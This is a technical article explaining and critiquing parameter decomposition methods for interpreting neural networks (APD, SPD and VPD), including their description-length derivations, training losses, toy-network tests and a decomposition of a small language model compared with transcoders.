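The second demand depends on what it means for a component to be in use. Braun and colleagues count a component as unused on an input only if the output stays nearly the same when one removes it, fully or partly, in any combination with the other unused components. If one only tested removing all the supposedly unused components at once, two components that cancel each other out would pass as unused, even though removing either one alone changes the output a great deal. Under the stricter definition, both are in use. This definition also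 rules out the lookup-table decomposition described earlier. It assumes that mechanisms combine by adding their weights, and Braun and colleagues say that whether this holds in real networks is an empirical question.

### Counting the bits

The derivation starts with the simplest case, in which every component is a rank-one matrix in a single layer. A rank-one matrix is a product uvᵀ of two vectors. Its output is u scaled by the dot product of v with the incoming activations. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number needed.

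For each input, a sender tells a receiver how strongly each component affects the output. This number is the component's attribution, and it takes α bits. Listing all C attributions takes Cα bits. If most of them are zero, the sender can name only the active components and give their attributions:

bits = (number of active components) × (α + log₂ C)

With 1,024 components and α = 8, the full list takes 8,192 bits. The short list takes 18 bits per active component, or 360 bits if 20 are active. The short list's length has the same form as the bound for SAEs, with attributions in place of feature values.

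Some mechanisms will have a higher rank or span several layers. Suppose two rank-one pieces are always active together. As separate components they need two attributions and two indices, or 36 bits. As one component they still need two attributions but only one index, which makes 26 bits. In general, let r be a component's rank, added up over all the network's matrices. Each time the component is active it takes αr + log₂ C bits, so the description length for an input is

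L = log₂ C × (number of active components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

The first term corresponds to the demand for few components and the second to the demand for simple ones, so a single count of bits yields both. Braun and colleagues then add a penalty for failing to match the weights:

loss = ‖θ* − ΣP‖² + β × (number active) + α × (total rank active)

β absorbs log₂ C. Like the SAE formula, this one doesn't count the bits needed to describe the components themselves, so only the strict definition of "unused" rules out lookup tables.

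### When two pieces become one

Two pieces are seldom always active together. Let p be the fraction of inputs on which both are active, and q the fraction on which exactly one is. As separate components, they take an average of

(2p + q)(α + log₂ C)

bits per input. A merged component is active whenever either piece is, and it always needs both attributions:

(p + q)(2α + log₂ C)

Subtracting the second amount from the first leaves p log₂ C − qα, so merging shortens the description when

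p log₂ C > qα

Merging two pieces saves one index each time both are active and adds α unnecessary bits each time only one is. With C = 1,024, an index takes 10 bits. If α = 8, merging therefore shortens the description when p/q, the ratio of inputs where both pieces are active to inputs where only one is, exceeds 0.8. If the two pieces are active equally often, this means that each is active on more than about 62 per cent of the inputs where the other is.

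The threshold depends on α, and so does the number of components. Suppose six rank-one pieces form three pairs, with p/q equal to 3, 1 and 0.5, and pieces from different pairs are never active together. With C still at 1,024, the same six pieces give anything from three to six components:

| α, in bits | Merging pays when p/q exceeds | Pairs that merge | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | all three | 3 |
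| 8 | 0.8 | those at 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.6 | the one at 3 | 5 |
| 32 | 3.2 | none | 6 |

At α = 0, everything merges back into the original network. Braun and colleagues therefore describe α as setting the resolution of the result. But in the derivation, α is the precision of an attribution, and it would be odd if the number of mechanisms in a network depended on whether someone records attributions to 8 bits or 16.

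The rule also merges unrelated pieces if both are common enough. Suppose two such pieces are each active on 70 per cent of inputs. Both are then active on 49 per cent and exactly one on 42 per cent, so p/q is 1.17 and they merge at α = 8. This happens because the code uses 10 bits to name a component, however common it is. The sender could instead use a code suited to each component's frequency to encode whether it is active, as in the entropy count for SAE features. The separate pieces would then take 13.0 bits per input and the merged one 15.0, so they would not be merged.

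A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments below the announcement of APD by Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Braun and colleagues developed it. APD computes one attribution for a whole component, so the reader asked why the number of bits needed to send it should grow with the component's rank. The derivation depends on that growth. If each component needed only one number, a merged pair would take (p + q)(α + log₂ C) bits, which is less than the separate pair takes if the two are ever active together. Merging would then nearly always shorten the description, and the shortest description would have the whole network as its only component.

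One of APD's authors replied that the sender is meant to encode the attribution of each rank-one piece separately, but conceded that this part of the mathematics is "still kind of unsatisfying". The receiver doesn't need the separate numbers to determine which components to switch on, so it is unclear how it would use them. The reader suggested keeping the rank penalty as a reasonable measure of simplicity and dropping the claim that it follows from the same count of bits.

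In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues give a different justification for the same formula, based on two kinds of reader. One studies the whole dataset, receives the list of components once, and then needs only indices. The other studies a single input and needs the actual numbers in the active matrices, and higher-rank matrices take more numbers to specify. The coefficient α expresses how much one cares about the second reader. It can hardly be a literal count of bits. A rank-one piece of a 768 × 768 matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. If α were 24,576 and there were 1,024 components, two pieces would merge only if they were active together about 2,500 times as often as separately. This justification is more coherent than the original one, but it makes the number of mechanisms depend explicitly on what the reader wants.

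### What training puts in place of the counts

Like L0, the number of active components and their rank change only in jumps, so Braun and colleagues replace each with something trainable.

For the number of active components, they use a selection in three steps:

1. Run the network on an input and compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Combining it with a component's entries gives an estimate of how much the output would change without that component. This is the component's attribution.
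2. Keep the k components with the largest attributions. In practice k is an average over a batch of inputs, as in BatchTopK SAEs.
3. Run the network again with only the sum of those components as its weights, and train them to reproduce the original output.

This substitution has three drawbacks. The researcher sets k in advance, so minimising the description length no longer determines the number of active components. The attributions are linear estimates, which can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off. For example, an attention layer that already gives nearly all its weight to one token has a gradient close to zero, even though removing the component responsible would change the output completely. Finally, the second run tests only one combination of removals, while the definition of an unused component covers all of them.

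To make up for the weak test, Braun and colleagues sometimes also train the second run to match some of the network's hidden activations. They don't want a perfect match everywhere, because they expect unused components to add a little noise, which later nonlinear steps filter out. They leave open how close the match should be.

For rank, they use the singular values of each matrix, which are the sizes of the rank-one pieces that a standard procedure splits it into. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero. The Schatten norm replaces that count with a sum of powers:

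λ₁ᵗ + λ₂ᵗ + …, with t between 0 and 1

With t near 0, the penalty would nearly equal the rank. The experiments used 0.9 or 1, which makes the penalty close to the matrix's total size. At 0.9, a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 4 has a penalty of 3.48, while a rank-two matrix with two singular values of 0.5 has a penalty of only 1.07. The rank-two matrix is more complex but gets the lower penalty because it is smaller. Shrinking a component also lowers its penalty without changing its rank, which conflicts with the requirement that the components add up to the full weights.

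Braun and colleagues acknowledge that even exact rank would have a drawback. Rank is a property of a matrix, so the total depends on how the network is laid out in layers. If one network carries out a computation with a rank-one piece in a single layer, and another spreads essentially the same computation over two layers, the second has twice the rank. At α = 8 and C = 1,024, the first takes 18 bits to describe and the second takes 26. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences, and they suggest, as speculation, one candidate from the theory of loss landscapes.

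### Tests on networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they believed they knew the right answer. The first was the standard toy model of superposition, which computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input feature uses one column of W, so the right decomposition has one rank-one component per column. In a version with 5 features and 2 hidden dimensions, ordinary matrix methods such as singular value decomposition could find at most 2 components, because W has rank 2. APD found all 5, and it also succeeded with 40 features in 10 dimensions. Each column had a component pointing in almost exactly the same direction (an average cosine similarity of at least 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). But the components were too short, at 89 per cent of the correct length in the small version and 94 per cent in the large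 one. Braun and colleagues suspect that the Schatten penalty conflicted with the output-matching loss.

The second network had to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons. It received 100 inputs, each usually zero, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each one. It used several neurons for each function and each neuron for several functions. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some that training would leave unused, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed if they spared the ones responsible for the active inputs, but changed a lot otherwise.

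Some components also carried part of a second function, though, and the choice of k explains much of this. One input was active at a time on average, but some batches contained more active inputs than that. With k = 1, APD had too few components for those batches and learned to combine two functions in one component. Braun and colleagues therefore chose k = 1.28. Most batches then had spare components, and APD spread some functions over several components.

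In the third network, the 50 neurons were split between two layers. APD again found components for the individual functions, and these components used neurons in both layers, which a method that works on one layer at a time would miss. APD made more errors than in the one-layer network, especially by combining two functions in one component. Limiting each component to rank one in each layer removed most of these errors.

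APD did worst on a network that Braun and colleagues built by hand to compute four wave-like functions, with ten neurons for each. Minor changes to the settings greatly changed the result. In the best example they selected from many runs, some of the weights for one function ended up in the component for another.

The need to tune the settings is a serious weakness in this evidence. Across the five experiments, the coefficient on simplicity ranged from 0.7 to 10 times the coefficient on output matching. The corresponding ratio in the ideal loss, α / log₂ C, has a meaning in bits, but the ratio in the trained version does not. Braun and colleagues often needed extensive tuning before the known mechanisms appeared. The experiments show that suitable settings exist, but not how to recognise them in a network whose mechanisms nobody knows.

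### Learning what can be removed

Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced both the gradient attributions and the choice of k. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

There can be more subcomponents than the rank of W, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents also take much less memory than APD components. An APD component is as large as the entire network, so it needs 50,000 numbers for a 1,000 × 50 matrix, while a subcomponent of that matrix needs only 1,050.

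SPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance on each input, written g. It ranges from 0, for a subcomponent that one can remove freely, to 1, for one that has to stay. Measuring g directly would mean trying endless combinations of removals, so a very small network learns to predict it for each subcomponent, from how far the incoming activations point along v. During training, SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor:

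m = g + (1 − g) × r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with g = 1 keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5 per cent of it, and one with g = 0 may lose any fraction. The network built from these weakened subcomponents must still reproduce the original network's output. Goodfire compares this to Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a tower that has to stay standing.

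Predicting g = 1 for everything would satisfy that requirement perfectly, because SPD would then never remove anything. SPD therefore also penalizes the sum of the importances, each raised to a power. This pushes every g towards 0, so g stays high only where removing the subcomponent would damage the output. Another loss makes the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and a final one repeats the removal test one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal.

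This comes much closer than APD to the strict definition of an unused component, because the random factors test partial removals in many combinations. But random sampling rarely finds the worst combination, a problem that the successor method, VPD, tries to address. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that some subcomponents may count as active when they need not, because each small network bases its prediction only on its own subcomponent and can't account for a later layer cancelling the effect.

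A subcomponent can have a causal importance of 1 even if the network could produce the same output without it. Suppose two subcomponents are interchangeable, and either is enough to produce the output. SPD can't set both importances to 0, because the random factors would sometimes remove both, but it can set one to 1 and the other to 0. Removing only the "important" one would then leave the output unchanged, and swapping the two values would give a description of the same length.

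The penalty acts on importances, not on the size of the weights, so it does not shrink the subcomponents. The table compares the two methods on the toy models of superposition. Direction is the subcomponents' average cosine similarity with the true columns of W, and length is the ratio of their length to that of the true columns.

| Network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
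|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, 2 dimensions, hidden identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions, hidden identity | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

In the last two networks, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged, in the middle of the narrow layer. This tests the claim that components don't split the way dictionary features do. In the smaller network, the layer does the same thing to all 5 features, so although a dictionary could have one entry for each, the correct decomposition is a single rank-two component. SPD should represent it as two subcomponents that are active on every input. It found exactly two of the 20 available, and ten in the larger network.

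A short calculation shows why five would not work. Suppose the 5 features point in evenly spaced directions f₁ to f₅ in the plane, as they often do in this toy model. One can write the identity matrix as

I = 0.4 × (f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ + f₄f₄ᵀ + f₅f₅ᵀ)

The five pieces correctly add up to the identity, but when an input contains only the first feature, the first piece returns just 40 per cent of it. The other pieces supply the rest, so they are in use too. If each piece were strong enough to work alone, the five would add up to 2.5 times the identity.

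SPD also handled a three-layer network that computed 102 functions with 51 neurons, whereas APD had struggled with networks deeper than two layers. Bushnaq and colleagues report that results on the deeper networks still varied with the random starting point, and that in the two-layer network the subcomponents were slightly too strong for reasons they don't understand.

In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split both weight matrices into roughly one component per function. SPD did the same for the matrix leading into the neurons, but in the matrix leading out of them it found 50 subcomponents that were active together whichever input was present. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these as one rank-50 component that passes on the neurons' results, much like the hidden identity. They now consider the APD result wrong and attribute it to a poor choice of k.

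APD's answer looks far shorter by the formula. With α = 8 and about 100 components, one active rank-one component takes about 15 bits, and one active rank-50 component takes about 407. The longer description is preferred only if the shorter one fails the removal test, and APD's version of that test was too weak to show the failure. The credibility of a short decomposition therefore depends on how strict a test it has passed. The case also casts doubt on treating the right answer as known, since Bushnaq and colleagues write that they were originally unsure which answer was right. They support the new one by citing cleaner reconstruction, less shrinkage and agreement with theoretical work that was still unpublished.

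SPD is easier to tune than APD, but its results still depend on the weight given to the importance penalty. When Bushnaq and colleagues set this weight too low on this network, several subcomponents became active for the same function. When they set it too high, importances fell well below 1, the output got worse, and the rank-50 component split into about one piece per function, similar to the decomposition they had just rejected.

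### The missing rank term and the missing groups

SPD has no separate penalty for complexity. Every subcomponent has rank one and sits in one matrix, so each active one takes the same α + log₂ C bits, and minimising the description length means minimising the number of active subcomponents. The importance penalty is a trainable proxy for that number. Dropping the rank term removed the Schatten norm's bias towards smaller weights and a setting that needed tuning.

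Rank one is a weak guarantee of simplicity. If two mechanisms write to the same direction u, their sum is uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ, which is also rank one. In their later paper on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical construction that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits fall into eight groups, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. Only one circuit is active at a time, so one component is active per input whether the decomposition has 64 components or 8. A penalty on the number of active components is therefore the same for both. The full formula gives a shorter description length to the wrong decomposition, in which each of the 8 components does eight unrelated jobs. Describing the active group takes 8 + log₂ 8 = 11 bits, while describing the active circuit takes 8 + log₂ 64 = 14 bits.

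SPD has the opposite problem with higher-rank mechanisms, which it splits into several subcomponents. In the 40-feature network with the hidden identity, ten subcomponents are active on every input. At α = 8, describing them takes about 136 bits as ten separate components out of 50, but about 85 bits if they are grouped into one component out of 41. SPD has no procedure for grouping them. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey could see which subcomponents belonged together because they knew what the toy networks were doing, and they left the general case to future work. In its earlier announcement of APD, Apollo Research outlined a plan to find rank-one pieces first and then group them in whatever way gives the shortest description per input.

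*Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2026) instead groups subcomponents by the correlation between their importance scores across inputs, and it recovered the known circuits in synthetic networks. Correlation and description length can produce different groupings. Two unrelated subcomponents that are each active on 70 per cent of inputs have a correlation of zero, so this method would not link them, whereas the merging rule at α = 8 and C = 1,024 would. The merging rule is better suited to the subcomponents of a hidden identity matrix. Their importance is close to 1 on nearly every input, which leaves little variation to correlate, but each is active only when the others are, so the merging rule joins them at any finite α.

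## What happens when the method is applied to a whole language model?

SPD's inventors tested it on toy networks whose mechanisms they more or less knew beforehand, but nobody has that knowledge of a language model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) used SPD on GPT-2 small and found that removing one or two rank-one pieces made the model less likely to associate Tiger Woods with "golf", while leaving unrelated facts largely intact. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all four layers of a 67-million-parameter language model they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

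Two problems appeared at this scale. Some decompositions passed SPD's random removal tests but could fail a targeted one, and some rank-one subcomponents seemed to perform two unrelated functions. The successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a loss for each problem.

### Why a short description needs a hard test

The lookup-table decomposition described earlier, with one made-up component per input, shows what a removal test has to catch. Take a network with a single weight, 2, which doubles its input, and a dataset of three inputs. The lookup table gives each input its own component, equal to 2. A leftover component of −4 makes the four add up to the true weight. For the input 1, the correct output is 2:

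| Components switched on | Total weight | Output for the input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| the input's own component | 2 | 2 |
| all four | 2 | 2 |
| its own and one other made-up component | 4 | 4 |
| its own and both other made-up components | 6 | 6 |
| its own and the leftover | −2 | −2 |

A method that checked only the first two rows would accept this decomposition and rate its description as short as possible, because each input uses only one component. APD's strict definition of an unused component, which VPD keeps, requires the output to stay the same under every combination of removals, and each of the last three rows shows a combination that fails. The correct decomposition, a single component of 2 that every input uses, passes because it has no unneeded components to interfere.

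Bushnaq and colleagues want this property so that they can combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network on one input and a second set explains it on another, switching on both sets should still give the right output on both inputs. In the lookup table, combining the explanations of two inputs doubles the weight to 4. An explanation of a whole network built from such pieces would be wrong on nearly every input.

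SPD's random removals can easily miss the worst combination. In the example above, a random draw is typically off by about 1.4, while the worst combination is off by 4. The gap can be far larger in a language model. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without a stricter test, they could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guessing.

VPD therefore trains against an adversary. Like SPD, it removes subcomponents at random, but it also runs an optimiser that searches for the removals that damage the output most, within limits set by each subcomponent's causal importance. The optimiser takes three steps on each batch, starting from where it stopped on the previous one, so the adversary keeps getting stronger without a fresh search each time.

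An adversary with complete freedom would be too strict, however. In a network that uses superposition, idle circuits each add a little noise to the output. If 100 of them each add or subtract 0.01, the noise usually comes to about 0.1. An adversary can raise it to about 0.5 by removing every idle circuit with a negative contribution. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition. It can then exploit a flaw that affects many texts, but it can't tune its choices to the noise in a single one.

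### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five quantities:

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | change in the output under the most damaging removals the adversary finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | change in the output under random removals | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | the number of subcomponents in use at each position in the text | 0.0002 |
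| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that are in use at many positions | 0.0001 |
| Delta | the difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents | 10,000,000 |

The two reconstruction losses measure the change in the output as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The random removals mainly keep training from stalling early on.

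The importance loss is SPD's sum of importances, each raised to a power p. VPD lowers p from 2 to 0.4 during training, because a small p brings the sum closer to a true count but makes optimisation harder. The delta loss has a very large weight because the differences are tiny. VPD also treats the remainder of each matrix as a component that is never needed, so the adversary may remove it too.

VPD replaces SPD's small networks for predicting importance with one large network that reads the language model's activations at every layer and position. Based on the layer sizes in the paper, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. The sender of an explanation doesn't need to transmit the network, because they can name the subcomponents in use. But to find out which subcomponents a new input will use, someone has to either run the network, which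 the decomposition does not explain, or test the subcomponents by ablation.

### Why rank one was not simple enough

As the previous section showed, several rank-one circuits can add up to a single rank-one matrix, and a penalty on the number of active subcomponents doesn't favour separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice, in some subcomponents that seemed to do one job when the incoming activations pointed along their input direction and an unrelated job when they pointed the opposite way.

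The frequency loss makes each use of a common subcomponent more expensive than each use of a rare one. Let s be the number of positions in a batch at which a subcomponent is in use. (The training code adds up importances raised to the power p, which gives a count when they are all 0 or 1.) Apart from an overall scale, the importance and frequency losses together charge

s + 0.5 s log₂(1 + s)

Take a subcomponent that is in use at 1,000 positions and contains two circuits, each responsible for half of them. The table shows what happens if VPD separates the circuits, depending on how many of the 1,000 positions need both:

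| Decomposition | Positions per subcomponent | Importance term alone | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| one subcomponent | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,984 |
| two, never needed together | 500 | 1,000 | 5,484 |
| two, overlapping at 80 positions | 540 | 1,080 | 5,983 |
| two, overlapping at 200 positions | 600 | 1,200 | 6,739 |

Splitting the circuits never lowers the importance term, but it lowers the combined penalty as long as the circuits overlap at fewer than about 80 positions. In the theoretical construction with 64 circuits in eight groups, full separation, which APD's formula ranked second, lowers the combined penalty by about 1.5 per use.

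The break-even point depends on the batch size, because s is a count, not a rate. Bushnaq and colleagues used batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, or 32,768 positions. With batches ten times larger, the same subcomponent would be in use at 10,000 positions, and the largest overlap at which splitting reduces the total penalty would fall from 8 per cent of those positions to about 6.3 per cent. More importantly, each doubling of the batch adds about 0.5 to the penalty for each use, which has the same effect as raising the weight on the importance term from 1 to 1.5. The paper starts from a penalty on the rate and absorbs the difference into the importance term, which is harmless at a fixed batch size. Changing the batch size without retuning the weights could produce a different number of subcomponents for the same network.

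The penalty also favours the lookup table, because it is 1.5 per use for a subcomponent in use at one position and 5.98 per use for one in use at 1,000 positions. VPD relies on the removal tests alone, not the two simplicity terms, to stop it from splitting a real mechanism into ever narrower pieces.

A reader of the paper's announcement on the forum LessWrong raised a related concern that the method relies on components mattering for only a few tokens, while the most important circuits may be useful on many. One of the paper's authors replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are nearly always in use, but would have trouble separating several such circuits in one layer and could not separate circuits that are always used together. The frequency loss partly supports the concern, since a subcomponent used at half of all positions incurs a penalty of about 8 per use.

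### Does the frequency loss count bits?

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the form of the frequency loss largely by trial, but they also offer a derivation from description length. Storing a subcomponent's numbers to b bits leaves a rounding error δ of about 2⁻ᵇ. They assume that this error does no harm where the subcomponent is idle, and that wherever it is in use the harm is proportional to δⁿ, for some whole number n. Over s positions the total harm is proportional to s × δⁿ. Keeping that below a fixed limit requires

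b ≥ (1/n) log₂ s + a constant

A common subcomponent therefore needs more precise numbers. If each of its s uses takes b bits, the total contains a term proportional to s log₂ s, which is the form of the frequency loss.

The paper doesn't compare the frequency loss with an actual code, and the loss compares unfavourably. An entropy code gives common subcomponents shorter names, so one used at 1,000 of 32,768 positions takes about 5 bits to name, and one used at 500 takes about 6. Splitting a subcomponent into two that are each used half as often therefore adds a bit per use, whereas the frequency loss rewards the split. But the names are a small part of the message if the sender also has to send the subcomponent's numbers. With n = 2, halving the use of a subcomponent with 1,536 numbers would save half a bit on each number, or 768 bits in all.

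Whether that saving exists depends on how often the sender transmits the numbers. If the message gives the dictionary once, the formula for b is right, but the sender transmits the bits for precision only once, not s times. Splitting a subcomponent then nearly doubles the bits needed to describe it, because the sender must transmit two entries at almost the same precision.

The alternative is to send the numbers again at every position. Each use then costs b bits, but each use also gets its own rounding error, so the total cost and the total harm both grow in proportion to s. The best precision minimises

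s × b + λ × s × 2⁻ⁿᵇ

for some λ that sets the price of harm. The factor s cancels, so rare and common subcomponents should have the same precision. The s log₂ s term appears only if the sender fixes the precision as for a dictionary sent once and then pays for it at every use. Such a message is possible, but it is longer than it has to be.

The frequency loss is therefore better understood as a direct penalty on subcomponents with several roles than as a count of bits. It may still be a good penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues found that it worked well enough, and that setting it too low tended to leave fewer subcomponents, which had more unrelated roles.

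### How much of the network 205 subcomponents explain

Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 weight matrices, leaving out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions. After training, 9,972 were still alive, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. At a typical position, 205 were in use.

The whole dictionary is not much shorter than the network. Each subcomponent has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so the 9,972 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The description is much shorter at each position, where the 205 subcomponents in use contain at most 0.8 million numbers, under 3 per cent of the number in the original matrices.

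The next table gives the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, when only part of the decomposition is switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its training run that the original network had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Switched on | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| all subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
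| those in use, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| those in use only | 2.94 | 12% |
| only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the subcomponents in use raises the loss by 0.23, so a code based on the reduced model would need about a third of a bit more per token of text. This increase is enough to undo most of the training. Adding back random fractions of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents improves the predictions, so some of them are evidently useful.

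The adversarial test is harsher. The adversary changes only what VPD marks as unneeded, but the model's divergence from its original predictions rose from 0.83 with 20 optimisation steps to 1.35 with 40, 3.84 with 80, 25.3 with 160 and 40.2 with 320. Guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so at 160 and 320 steps the model is confidently wrong.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because of the noise from idle circuits, but they believe much more robustness is achievable. They don't know how much is enough, but they suggest requiring robustness to the removals somebody might realistically make while studying or editing the model. That is reasonable, but the figure of 205 still depends on the strength of one adversary. A stronger adversary would probably force VPD to count more subcomponents as needed.

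Many of the subcomponents have recognisable roles. One is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and another on the word "it". Two others, in the first of the model's later attention layers, direct attention to recent tokens. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text and has several heads, which can each draw on different positions. The two subcomponents are in use at 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of positions and influence several heads at once, so describing the heads one at a time would split a single behaviour among them.

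Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They changed the output direction of a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text, more than conventional fine-tuning with 947 examples. Fine-tuning with only ten examples did less damage than the edit near the emoticons but more elsewhere. They chose this task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, so the result shows that editing a subcomponent can change a chosen behaviour, but not that this would work for most subcomponents.

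### Comparisons with transcoders

A transcoder, a relative of the SAE, reads the input to one of a model's neuron layers and predicts the layer's output as a sum of a few features, so it can replace the layer. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to later layers as well. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four neuron layers of their model with each method's version in turn. For a given number of active elements, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did under three ways of counting those elements, including one based on active parameters.

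Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while the transcoders had trained to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's sparsity advantage disappeared. The best transcoders with 16 features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders did well only under the conditions of their training. Some had trained on clean inputs, the activations that the original model would have computed. Others had trained on inputs that already contained the errors of earlier replacements. The table shows how much each method raised the loss under both conditions:

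| Method | Tested under its training conditions | Tested under the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A transcoder trained on inputs that contain other transcoders' errors seems to learn to correct for those errors as well as to imitate its layer. Its description is short and its output is good, but the description is partly of the other transcoders. VPD is less able to correct for errors because it can only switch parts of the original matrices on and off. This is better evidence for VPD than the first comparison because it concerns mechanistic faithfulness, not just description length.

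Bushnaq and colleagues compared how easily people might understand the pieces by giving a language model several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that does not, and asking it to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. The researchers had to ignore importances below 0.1 to get this result, but doing so barely affected the predictions.

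The two approaches differ most in splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half to four times the original number of subcomponents, and about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed alive each time, under a somewhat different definition of "alive" from the one above. In transcoders, the number of live features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The removal test explains the difference, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow versions, switching several on together would make the mechanism's effect too strong, as in the lookup table.

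They also tested directly for split features by checking whether a piece from a small decomposition had more than one close match in a large one. This was true of 57.0 per cent of features in a per-layer transcoder and 2.7 per cent of VPD subcomponents. The 2.7 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a subcomponent with no close match also counts as unsplit, and VPD subcomponents match poorly between runs. When only the random starting point changed, the average similarity between best matches for VPD was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 when trained layer by layer and 0.44 when trained on the final output.

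VPD seems more consistent in how many subcomponents it uses than in which ones. Two runs can divide the network differently but give descriptions of about the same length, so length can't be used to choose between them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful.

They also correct a result from their work on SPD. A high importance penalty had seemed to split a rank-50 component into one piece per function. They traced this to an error in the causal importance formula that allowed slightly negative values. Most of the splitting disappeared when they fixed it.

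The evidence for whole-model decomposition still comes from a small model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares VPD with three alternatives on only one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

### Grouping subcomponents by description length

SPD had no procedure for grouping the subcomponents that belong to one mechanism. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the grouping with the smallest cost:

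cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in group i, and sᵢ is the number of positions at which at least one of them is in use. This is APD's description length, applied after training instead of during it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put every subcomponent in its own group.
2. Repeatedly merge a pair of groups, picked at random from among the few merges that lower the cost most, until only one group is left.
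3. Go back to the point at which merging stopped reducing the cost, and use the groups from that point.

The random choice in the second step helps the procedure avoid getting stuck with a poor early merge.

The printed formula for the change in description length mistakenly counts the positions where both groups are in use. As printed, it implies that every merge would reduce the description length, and that merging two groups that are never used together would reduce it most. The paper's rule for choosing α follows only if the formula counts positions where at least one group is in use.

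That rule is APD's merging rule, applied to two equally common subcomponents. With 10,000 groups, α = 6.6 merges them if more than half of each one's uses coincide with the other's, while α = 60 merges them only if more than 90 per cent do. Bushnaq and colleagues offer the rule as a guide to choosing α, so the researcher decides how much coincidence makes two pieces one mechanism and works out the value of α in bits from that. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because most subcomponents made sense alone. One group they did find useful combined subcomponents from two attention layers that all responded to opening angle brackets.

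The procedure compares subcomponents only at the same position in the text, so it can miss some mechanisms. In an induction head, a common attention mechanism that continues a repeated sequence, one part may act at the current token and another at an earlier one. The two parts might never be active at the same position, in which case the description-length formula would not group them together.

In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a follow-up at Goodfire, Mayner tested whether subcomponents should be grouped by coincidence, meaning that they are in use together. On 20 decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms, grouping by coincidence scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 is chance. The main alternative, grouping by the similarity of their effects on the output, scored −0.01, although Mayner had expected it to do better.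 The score for coincidence depended on the importance threshold used to decide when a subcomponent counts as in use. It was 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1, but 0.76 with 0.01, the default in VPD's clustering.

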